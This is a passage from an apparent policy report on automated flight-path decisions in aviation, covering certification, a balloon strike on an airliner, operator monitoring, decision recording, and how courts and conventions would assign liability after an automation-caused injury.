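Blanks and colleagues raise the option of writing contingency actions into the operations specifications, the FAA-approved conditions under which an airline flies. The freighter's turn after losing its link would then be a procedure that the airline chose and the FAA approved before departure. This is probably the most practical answer for predictable failures, but it doesn't cover a storm that also closes the agreed detour. Blanks and colleagues leave open whether software should ever decide for itself to break a rule. EASA's proposed Level 3 guidance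 doesn't settle who is responsible either.

Moving a decision into software also changes the evidence a regulator needs. With a crew on board, the regulator relies on training and airline procedures for much of its assurance that the aircraft will avoid storms sensibly. If software chooses the route, engineers have to build that judgement into the design, and airline staff have to check that the result suits their routes. Approving the aircraft first and the operation later could leave some of this judgement unchecked by either approval.

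### A balloon at an airliner's cruising level

Some vehicles without normal aircraft certification already change altitude in airspace used by airliners. On 16 October 2025, a United Airlines Boeing 737 MAX with 112 people on board struck an object at 36,000 feet near Moab, Utah. The impact broke the first officer's windshield and sprayed both pilots with glass. The captain had cuts on his arm, and the crew diverted safely to Salt Lake City.

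Shepardson reports in *Pilots were showered with glass in weather balloon strike, probe shows* that WindBorne Systems, which flies long-duration weather balloons, said it believed one of its balloons had hit the aircraft. The NTSB's preliminary report is more cautious, describing a collision with "an object" and giving no probable cause.

The report's figures fit the company's explanation well. WindBorne lost contact with the balloon between 06:36 and 06:44, and the collision happened at 06:43. The estimated collision point is about 8.4 nautical miles north-east of the balloon's last reported position. In the reported south-westerly wind of 73 knots, the balloon would have drifted that far in just under seven minutes. Its last reported altitude was 35,936 feet, and the airliner's recorder showed 36,002 feet.

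The balloon could drop ballast to climb, and an avionics package handled flight control. In the hour before the collision, it had moved between 35,800 and 36,200 feet. The NTSB does not say whether software or a person chose that altitude, or how the balloon descended. The collision is therefore weak evidence about automatic decisions, but much better evidence that a vehicle able to change altitude can stay at a busy cruising level with nobody separating it from airliners.

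The two were closing at about 468 knots, or nearly 8 nautical miles a minute. The captain saw something in the distance, but it hit before he could tell the first officer. He doesn't mention a collision warning in his account, and TCAS can't detect an object that has no transponder.

Part 101 of the US aviation rules covers unmanned free balloons and exempts the lightest from most of its requirements, though nobody may operate one in a way that creates a hazard. Heavier balloons need equipment such as a radar reflector and two independent ways to end the flight. WindBorne says its balloon weighed 2.4 pounds at launch, well below the limits for the exemption. A notice to pilots had covered the launch from Spokane, Washington, but expired almost 14 hours before the collision.

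Sorting balloons by weight addresses how hard they hit, though glass injured the captain even with a windshield design that had passed a test with a four-pound bird. Weight has little to do with the chance of a collision, which depends on where the balloon goes and how long it stays there. For example, a rule could also require any balloon that can hold or choose an altitude used by airliners to carry a light transponder or send controllers regular position reports.

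WindBorne said it had always tried to exceed the Part 101 standards and had strengthened its safeguards at once, according to AirlineGeeks' *Investigators Trace 737 Windshield Impact to Lost Weather Balloon* (2025). Soon after the collision, the company said its balloons would spend less time between 30,000 and 40,000 feet and that it was speeding up work on automatic avoidance using live flight data. Avoidance would have to begin early, because a balloon that could climb at 200 feet a minute would need five minutes to gain 1,000 feet, and an airliner at the speed in this collision would cover 39 miles in that time. A balloon that had lost contact with the ground would need another source of that flight data.

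### After approval

Approval depends on assumptions about the link, the staff and the software, and the operator has to keep checking that these remain true. US airlines must already run a safety management system, a formal process for finding hazards and measuring whether precautions work. Blanks and colleagues ask whether this process still works when software makes the decisions. It probably does, provided the operator records those decisions in enough detail.

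#### Training

Supervising three aircraft takes different skills from flying one. Blanks and colleagues question whether tests of eyesight and hand-flying make sense for automated aircraft. More useful tests would include taking over a colleague's aircraft in bad weather, rejecting a plausible but wrong detour, and explaining a lost-link plan to a controller by telephone. Instructors should introduce some failures without warning. Dispatchers and maintenance staff also need training if their settings or repairs can change the aircraft's decisions.

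#### Performance monitoring

The operator should record each route the system proposes, how the remote pilot and controller respond, each time the monitor blocks the system, and every loss of the link. It can then compare the counts with the rates assumed in the safety assessment. Suppose 50 freighters each fly eight hours a day, for a total of 12,000 hours in a 30-day month, and the assessment assumed one serious loss of link per 1,000 hours. The operator should expect about 12 a month. If the assumed rate is right, 20 or more would occur in only about 2% of months, so 20 would be a reasonable trigger for an investigation.

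Rare and dangerous events need a stricter rule. By the safety assessment's figures, the monitor should miss a wrong climb once in 100 million flight hours. This fleet flies 146,000 hours a year, so that would be about once in 700 years. If it happens in the first year, the assessment is almost certainly wrong, and the operator should act without waiting for it to happen again.

#### Software changes

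An operator might change its storm margin from 20 to 25 miles within a range the regulator has already approved. A new method of forecasting storms, however, is a design change and needs approval from the regulator or from an organisation with delegated authority, such as Merlin in New Zealand. Delegation can get a safety fix into service sooner, but it also lets a company judge the importance of its own changes, as Boeing did when it expanded MCAS. Any change that lets the software act in new conditions or make larger manoeuvres should go back to the regulator.

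The manufacturer can first run a new version on recorded flights, then on aircraft in service with its outputs hidden, as NASA did with its planner at Alaska Airlines. If the results are good, a few aircraft can use it before the rest. Supervisors need to know which version each aircraft has, particularly if two versions respond differently to a lost link. The operator should keep the previous version ready to reinstall, as airlines did with the A320.

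#### Grounds for suspension

The operator and the regulator should agree in advance on what will stop the system, because a company with cargo waiting will find it hard to decide fairly on the day. Reasonable grounds would include:

- an unsafe manoeuvre that gets past the monitor
- an aircraft that departs from its agreed lost-link plan without a valid reason
- more link failures than the assessment allows, until someone finds the cause
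- a software version or setting that nobody approved
- too few qualified supervisors for the number of aircraft in flight

The FAA can use an airworthiness directive to ground an aircraft type or order changes to it, and it can suspend an operator's certificate, but a smaller step is often enough. The operator of an airliner with a crew could set the rerouting system to advise only and keep flying. An aircraft with no pilot on board could use that setting only while its link to the ground worked, so its operator would have to put a pilot back in the cockpit or cancel flights on days when storms were likely.

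## Establishing what happened and who answers for it

Suspending a rerouting system protects later flights, but a passenger who has already been hurt will want to know why the aircraft changed its path and who will pay. Suppose the example airliner is flying from Los Angeles to Toronto with two pilots, and the airline is approved to let the system start a climb by itself. The system requests flight level 370 by data link to avoid a storm, the controller agrees, and the aircraft climbs without a command from either pilot. But the storm has grown faster than the system calculated, and near the top of the climb the aircraft hits severe turbulence with the seat-belt sign off. The jolt throws a passenger against the ceiling and breaks two of her vertebrae.

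### Recording a machine's decision

To reconstruct the decision, investigators need to know more than how the aircraft moved:

| What to record | In this case | On a typical airliner's crash recorders |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs, with source and age | Radar image stamped 4 minutes ago, with scans up to 20 minutes older | The aircraft's own speed, altitude and position, but no ground radar image |
| Alternatives | The climb, and a detour 30 miles south | None |
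| Reason for the choice | The score of each route and the limits applied | None |
| Software version and settings | The planner's version number and its 5,000-foot storm margin | Usually only in maintenance records |
| Handovers | When the system took authority, what it told the pilots, and any override | Autopilot modes and disconnection |
| Messages | The request and the clearance | Radio calls, and data link messages on many newer aircraft |

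US rules require most airliners built since August 2002 to record 88 types of flight data. From these, investigators could establish when the climb began, that the autopilot flew it and how violent the turbulence was, but not that a detour was available or why the system selected the climb. After Autoland's two activations over Austin, the NTSB found the sequence of events in a maintenance computer, which manufacturers don't build to survive a crash.

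Many voice recorders keep only the last two hours. If the injury seemed minor and the crew flew on to Toronto, three hours away, the recorder would record over whatever the pilots said about the climb. A 2024 US law requires recorders to keep 25 hours, but airlines have until 2030 to refit older aircraft.

With a complete record, engineers can run the same software version on the same inputs, then change one input at a time. If the planner switches to the detour when they give it the true age of the radar scans, the old data helped cause the injury. If it still chooses the climb, the storm margin or the ranking of routes is more likely at fault. The system should save the scores and limits it used at the time, because an explanation that another program writes afterwards may be plausible but wrong. The aircraft's clock and the controller's also have to agree, because a ten-second difference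 could reverse the apparent order of an alert and a pilot's reply.

Storage is not a major obstacle. If the planner compares 20 routes every 10 seconds and saves a kilobyte of data about each, it produces 180 megabytes in 25 hours, slightly more than a modern flight data recorder collects in that time. Radar images take more space, but the aircraft could record an identifier for each image while the weather provider keeps the image.

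The Law Commission's *Aviation Autonomy* (2026), a review of the law in England and Wales, recommends making flight data recorders mandatory on autonomous drones and air taxis. The recommendation wouldn't cover crewed airliners, and an ordinary recorder would still leave out the rejected routes. The World Economic Forum's *AI in aviation* (2026), an article by Eding Yi of the University of Hong Kong, comes closer to what the table lists. Yi wants systems to record the information they received, the alternatives they considered and the reason for their choice. Yi also proposes treating each handover between an operator, the aircraft and a digital service as "a governed event", which would ensure that changes of authority are recorded.

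### Why safety investigators don't assign blame

Annex 13, ICAO's standard for accident investigation, makes preventing accidents the sole purpose of an investigation. Investigators do not apportion blame or liability, and they must work separately from any court or regulator that does.

Keeping safety investigations separate from decisions about blame makes people more willing to admit mistakes, because the admission is less likely to be used against them. Prevention and blame also raise different questions. Investigators might recommend that every planner check the age of radar scans, even if nobody was careless in omitting the check. A court would have to decide whether omitting it broke a legal duty to a particular passenger.

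In the United States, federal law keeps the NTSB's report and its finding of probable cause out of lawsuits for damages. Lawyers may still use the investigators' factual material, so a good decision record would help both the safety investigation and the lawsuit. Safety and legal inquiries are less separate in some other countries, where prosecutors can immediately open their own investigation and seize the recorders. Annex 13 protects voice recordings and witness statements, but a national authority can release them if it decides that disclosure matters more than the harm to future investigations.

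The NTSB lets manufacturers take part in its investigations because they understand their equipment, but it excludes lawyers and insurers. If the planner is complicated, investigators could come to depend on the manufacturer, which may be the only organisation able to replay the planner's decision. A manufacturer could prevent this by depositing each software version, and the means to run it, with an independent body before it enters service.

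### Four kinds of accountability

Blanks and colleagues define accountability as the obligation to answer for an action, and they deliberately leave legal liability out of their paper. In practice the injured passenger's case could produce four quite different kinds of answer:

| Kind | Who decides | What they have to establish | Possible result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compensation | The parties or a civil court | A legal ground for payment, which may not require fault | Money for the passenger |
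| Regulatory sanction | The FAA or another authority | A broken rule | A fine or a suspended certificate |
| Criminal guilt | A criminal court | An offence, to a high standard of proof | A fine or prison |
| Duty to correct | The manufacturer, the airline and the regulator | A danger that could recur | New software or a limit on its use |

The duty to correct a defect should come first, and it doesn't depend on a finding of fault. US manufacturers must report certain dangerous failures to the FAA within 24 hours of identifying them. If the planner on every aircraft relies on old scans, the FAA can order a change before it is settled who should have noticed the problem.

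Countries differ widely on criminal guilt. After the Japanese near miss of January 2001, in which nobody died, prosecutors charged two controllers with professional negligence, and Japan's Supreme Court upheld their convictions in 2010. British law makes it an offence to breach many aviation safety rules, but the Law Commission found the provision unclear, especially its defences, and wants the government to reform it. The offence of hijacking also needs revision because it currently requires the hijacker to be on board. Someone who took over the rerouting system from the ground would have to face a different charge.

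### What the airline owes the passenger

The flight crosses a border, so the Montreal Convention of 1999 governs the claim against the airline. An airline is liable when an accident on board causes death or bodily injury. The US Supreme Court has defined an accident as an unexpected or unusual event external to the passenger, and severe turbulence normally qualifies. The passenger doesn't have to prove that a person or software made a mistake.

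The Convention divides the passenger's damages into two tiers. The boundary has been 151,880 special drawing rights, a unit based on several currencies, since 28 December 2024, according to ICAO's *2024 Revised Limits of Liability Under the Montreal Convention 1999* (2024). ICAO's *International air travel liability limits set to increase, enhancing customer compensation* (2024) gives this as about $202,500 at the October 2024 exchange rate. Up to the boundary, the airline must pay for the harm the passenger proves, less any share due to her own negligence. Above it, the airline can avoid paying by showing that it wasn't negligent, as the South African law firm Deneys explains. It can also avoid paying this part by proving that the harm was solely someone else's fault.

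The boundary doesn't cap the claim, although people often call it a limit. The ticket notice that IATA (2024) circulated to airlines states that there are no financial limits for death or bodily injury.

If the passenger's losses come to $700,000, the airline owes about $202,500 whatever the cause. To avoid paying the other $497,500, it would have to prove that it took care in choosing the system, setting its margins and training the crew, and that the pilots acted properly. Under the Convention, negligence by the airline's agents also counts against it. A company that chose routes for the airline from the ground during the flight might well be an agent, but a manufacturer that delivered equipment years earlier probably isn't.

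Moving a decision from the crew to a manufacturer's software could therefore make it easier for an airline to defend against upper-tier claims. Its lower-tier liability would stay the same, but a badly injured passenger might have to pursue the manufacturer for damages above that tier. The protection also depends on the ticket. On a flight from Los Angeles to New York, a passenger connecting to London under one ticket would be covered, while one flying only to New York would normally have to prove negligence under US law.

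Stovold and Wilson (2026), in *Autonomous aircraft and the Montreal Convention 1999*, argue that the Convention can accommodate autonomous aircraft because it regulates carriers, not their technology. Kazakhstan asked ICAO in 2025 to study a new international agreement on liability for autonomous flight, but ICAO did not take it up as a new project. Stovold and Wilson see no sign that it will before its next ordinary assembly in 2028. They expect the first lawsuits to depend on software design and product performance, which the Convention leaves to national law.

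The Law Commission also expects the present system to keep working. Some respondents to its consultation warned that the guaranteed minimum may become too low, though they preferred to update the Convention for all aircraft. British law separately makes an aircraft's owner strictly liable for damage to people and property on the ground.

### Recovering the money from others

An airline, or more often its insurer, may settle with the passenger and then try to recover the money. The Convention does not prevent this, but different rules apply to each potential defendant.

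#### The manufacturer and the software supplier

In the United States, product liability is mostly state law. A claimant can argue that a product departed from its design, that the design was defective, or that the warnings were inadequate. The design argument fits this case best. The planner relied on the radar image's time stamp, although the NTSB had warned in 2012 that such images can contain data much older than the time stamp indicates. Designing the planner to assume the worst-case age would have cost little, and a replay could show whether it would have changed the route.

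US courts have disagreed about whether software sold by itself is a product, but a planner built into an aircraft's equipment is part of one. Contracts for aircraft and avionics often restrict what the buyer can recover, which may be a bigger obstacle for the airline. The passenger never signed such a contract, so her direct claim against the manufacturer may be stronger than the airline's.

The EU is making product liability claims easier. Its *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces a law from 1985. Cuatrecasas' *New directive on liability for defective products* (2024) notes that a product now includes software, even when it is integrated into something else. Developers of AI systems count as manufacturers, according to DataGuidance's *EU* (2024). The new rules apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. EU Monitor's *Directive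 2024/2853* gives the same date as the deadline for national implementation. Airliners can fly for 25 years or more, so courts will apply the old rules to some aircraft for a long time.

Under the directive, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. It can also presume a defect, or a link between the defect and the injury, when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. A manufacturer with no decision record could find it hard to rebut that presumption.

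The European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, in 2022. It would have made claims based on fault easier, for example by letting courts presume that a careless act had caused an AI system's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. The withdrawal matters little to the injured passenger, since the airline must already disprove its own negligence under the Montreal Convention, but it matters more to someone claiming against a company that neither the Convention nor the product rules cover.

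#### The weather provider

American courts have rejected the argument that aeronautical charts are information and not products, though a weather provider may make the same argument about what it sells. In *Brocklesby v. United States* (1985), a federal appeals court upheld a verdict against the publisher Jeppesen over its chart of an approach in Alaska, although the flawed procedure came from the government. A radar image sent in the same form to every aircraft resembles a chart, but a forecast that a meteorologist prepares for one flight looks more like a service, so an airline suing over the forecast would probably have to show negligence.

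The EU directive excludes information as such, but it covers a digital service on which a product depends and gives live traffic data for a navigation system as an example. If the manufacturer built the radar feed into the planner, the feed would probably count as a component, and the manufacturer would answer for it too.

#### The controller

Suppose the controller had heard from an aircraft ahead that turbulence at flight level 370 was severe, and approved the climb without passing this on. In the United States, the government would answer for the controller's negligence under the Federal Tort Claims Act. In December 2025 it admitted liability for that year's collision between an airliner and an Army helicopter near Washington, citing failings by a controller and the helicopter's crew. But the same law bars suits over policy choices, and the Supreme Court held in 1984 that these include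 the FAA's decisions about how closely to inspect a design during certification. Suing the FAA for approving the planner would therefore be much harder than suing over the controller's failure to pass on the turbulence report.

IFATCA argues that controllers shouldn't answer for systems they can't anticipate. That is a reasonable defence when an aircraft does something unexpected, but it is weak here because passing on a report of severe turbulence is ordinary work, whether the request to climb came from a pilot or a computer.

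Companies, rather than the state, often run the newer traffic services for drones. The Law Commission wants these providers to have cover for their liabilities and, when one relies on another, to agree how to divide liability between them. Air traffic control organisations in Britain must already do both.

#### Dividing $700,000

In a hypothetical case, a court might assign 50% of the responsibility to the avionics manufacturer, 20% to its software supplier, 10% to the weather provider and 20% to the government. If the airline had paid the whole $700,000 claim, it would recover $350,000, $140,000, $70,000 and $140,000 from them respectively, unless a contract prevented it. In practice, these parties' insurers would probably negotiate the shares, since the experts needed for a trial could cost more than the compensation for the injury.

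### Three changes to the facts

#### The pilots could have overridden the climb

In the original case, the pilots had no sign that the storm had grown. If the aircraft's own weather radar had shown the storm's rising tops for 90 seconds and the pilots had not intervened, the airline would probably lose its defence against upper-tier liability, because the pilots' negligence counts as the airline's. The passenger would then be better off, because one defendant, the airline, would owe her the full $700,000.

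The airline would be worse off when it tried to recover the money. If the court put 40% of the responsibility on the crew, the airline would bear $280,000 of the cost. The manufacturer would argue that the crew could have used the override button. The airline could answer with the decision record, which might show that the system had displayed the route as clear, and with the experiments in which pilots failed to notice what their automation was doing. A court should ask whether the button worked and whether these pilots had enough time and information to use it.

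#### The system met its specification

Even if the software did exactly what its specification required, the passenger can argue that the specification was unsafe. Her best evidence would be the specification's rule on time stamps, because a safer rule was easy to write.

FAA approval helps the manufacturer's defence, but the manufacturer can still be held liable. In *Sikkelee v. Precision Airmotive* (2016), a federal appeals court held that certification did not automatically displace state product liability law. Under the EU directive, complying with legal requirements is a defence only if those requirements caused the defect. Another exemption covers defects that nobody could have discovered with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, but the NTSB's warning would make it hard to use here. If the airline had reduced the storm margin from 5,000 feet to 3,000, the airline could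 bear much of the responsibility, depending on what the manufacturer had told it about that setting.

#### The airline had not installed an update

Suppose the manufacturer had released a version that checked the age of the scans, and the airline had not installed it. The outcome would depend on what the airline knew and what it was required to do. If the FAA had ordered the change and the deadline had passed, the airline would have broken a rule and would have little chance of proving it had taken care. If the manufacturer had described the update as a minor improvement to be installed within 18 months, the manufacturer would be responsible for the inadequate warning.

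The manufacturer might also have known about the fault and released nothing. Under the EU directive, it remains liable for a defect caused by a missing safety update if providing one was within its control. Prighter's *Recital 31* reproduces a similar point from the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, that a lack of security updates could lead to strict liability. That Act excludes certified aviation equipment, so it mainly helps here to explain the directive. In each of these cases, the parties need to know which software was running on the day, and a recorded version number would show this immediately.

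### The courts after Überlingen and the 737 MAX

These invented shares look neater than the ones real litigation produces. The Überlingen collision and the two 737 MAX crashes each involved an automatic system, people who received conflicting or misleading information, and organisations that had created the conditions for failure.

| | Überlingen | 737 MAX |
|---|---|---|
| Compensation for families | Skyguide, the Swiss air traffic control company, and the Swiss and German governments paid many of them; some also won a case against the TCAS makers | Boeing settled most claims and accepted liability for the Ethiopian Airlines crash |
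| Individuals | A Swiss court convicted four Skyguide managers and acquitted four other employees | A US jury acquitted a former Boeing chief technical pilot |
| Organisations | A German court held Germany liable to the Tupolev's operator; a settlement ended the appeal | Boeing paid to defer a fraud charge, which a judge later dismissed |

The controller on duty at Überlingen never faced a court, because a man who had lost his wife and children in the collision killed him in 2004. The Swiss court examined who had allowed one controller to work alone at night, and in 2007 it gave three managers suspended prison sentences and fined a fourth. It thus convicted people who had shaped the controller's work but were not directly involved in his last instruction.

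In 2006, the court in Konstanz, Germany, treated the negligence of the Swiss company Skyguide as Germany's own, because Germany had left part of its airspace to Skyguide without a valid treaty. An authority that lets a private service manage traffic could face a similar argument if the legal basis is defective. In Spain, a Barcelona appeal court held Honeywell and ACSS, the companies behind the TCAS equipment, liable to some of the families in 2012, even though the Tupolev's crew had acted against the equipment's advice.

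In the MAX cases, the US Justice Department accused Boeing of deceiving the FAA about MCAS. Boeing agreed in 2021 to pay more than $2.5 billion, most of it to airlines. The department later found that Boeing had broken the agreement, but agreed in 2025 to drop the charge in return for more payments and spending on safety. A judge dismissed the case that November, and some victims' families challenged the decision. Mark Forkner, who had dealt with the FAA on pilot training, was the only individual to stand trial, and a jury acquitted him in 2022.

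Boeing's civil liability was much clearer. In November 2021 it accepted sole liability for compensating the families of those killed on the Ethiopian flight, and the families gave up claims for punitive damages. Four years later, a Chicago jury awarded more than $28 million to one victim's family in the first of these cases to reach a verdict. Families could be compensated without a criminal conviction, but the civil cases did not establish which people at Boeing should have acted differently.

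### The moral crumple zone

When a system fails, the nearest human can take the blame despite having had little control over it. Madeleine Clare Elish, a researcher on technology and society, named this problem in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, a person absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers. Her examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and Air France Flight 447, whose crew lost control of an Airbus A330 over the Atlantic in 2009 after the autopilot disconnected.

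The King Air crew let Autoland finish their flight. The Air Current judged that if the landing had failed, "the pilots almost certainly would have been faulted", whether or not they had the information to supervise the system. Garmin would not tell the magazine which certification requirements regulators had relaxed, so the crew presumably didn't know either.

One objection to Elish's idea is that the nearest human may deserve much of the blame. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while the safety driver was apparently watching a video on her phone. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. As Elish would expect, Uber had designed a job that invited inattention, which blaming the driver can hide. But the driver also had a plain duty to watch the road, and calling someone a crumple zone can make that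 kind of duty easy to overlook.

Elish also argues from selected cases, which can't show how often the wrong party is blamed. Experiments on public attitudes give mixed results. Edmond Awad and colleagues found in 2020 that when a driver and an automated car both made mistakes, people blamed the driver more. Peng Liu and Yong Du later found that people blamed the automation and its creators more. The MAX litigation is also a counterexample, since Boeing eventually accepted liability after early public criticism of the pilots.

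The idea is most useful as a warning to people who assign duties before an accident. Brandon Suarez of Reliable Robotics asked The Air Current what information or capability a person needs before anyone can hold them accountable. For the turbulence case, a fair answer would include a display that shows the age of the storm data, enough time to read it, and an override that doesn't leave the aircraft at a level used by oncoming traffic.

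### Following the decision chain

In the World Economic Forum article, Yi proposes that everyone whose choices shaped the decision be accountable for it. For the climb, this would include the engineers who set the planner's objective, the manufacturer that integrated the planner, the airline that chose its settings, the regulator that approved it and any supervisor expected to intervene. Yi adds that a person can be formally responsible without having the time, information or technical means to control the outcome.

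Yi also sets out five conditions for delegating a decision:

- legal permission to make it (authority)
- evidence that the system performs well enough (assurance)
- records that allow others to reconstruct it (auditability)
- a check that the permission still holds when conditions change (adaptability)
- a person or organisation able to explain and correct it (answerability)

On the example flight, the climb would meet the condition on authority but fail the one on adaptability, because the approval assumed fresh radar data and stayed in force when the data grew old. This is a better diagnosis than "computer error". But Yi only proposes the scheme and doesn't explain how to divide the cost or who should pay first. With five parties in the chain, an injured person could wait years while each blamed the others. The Montreal Convention solves that problem by having a single payer, so the chain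 should govern what happens after the passenger is paid.

In the Law Commission's view, anyone who can intervene in an uncrewed aircraft's flight remains its remote pilot and, on commercial flights, should have the commander's responsibilities. If nobody can intervene, most of those responsibilities should move to the operator. The Commission decided against creating a separate "flight supervisor" role for people who intervene only occasionally, partly because it would be hard to distinguish from a remote pilot's.

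A clear rule about responsibility lets everyone know their duties before take-off, but it could also create a moral crumple zone, where a person takes the blame for events they had little control over. A remote pilot whose three aircraft meet a storm at the same time can intervene in every flight, but not soon enough to prevent the last detour. The law would be fairer if it held the operator responsible when the operator hadn't left the pilot a realistic chance to act.

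#### What insurers want

Insurers have a direct financial interest in how these questions are settled, because better records help them set prices, resist doubtful claims and pass costs to another company's insurer. British motor insurers have pressed for data showing whether a driver or an automated car was in control before a crash. Respondents to the Law Commission called access to incident data critical, and wanted insurance requirements for drones to depend on the risk of the operation instead of the aircraft's weight. Stovold and Wilson's law firm, DAC Beachcroft, has a large insurance practice, so their confidence in the existing Convention is not entirely disinterested. The request for data is still a good one, because an injured passenger needs the same evidence.

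The Commission also asked the government to consider war risk, which ordinary aviation policies commonly exclude along with hijacking and sabotage. If false satellite signals from a conflict zone had caused the climb, the airline's ordinary insurer and its war-risk insurer could each argue that the other should pay.

Contracts could prevent some of these disputes. Before the rerouting system enters service, the airline, manufacturer, software supplier and weather provider could agree on who keeps each record and for how long, who may run a replay, and who must issue a correction. They could also agree on a provisional split of any claim, to be adjusted once the replay is complete. The contracts would not bind the passenger, who could still sue any of the parties.
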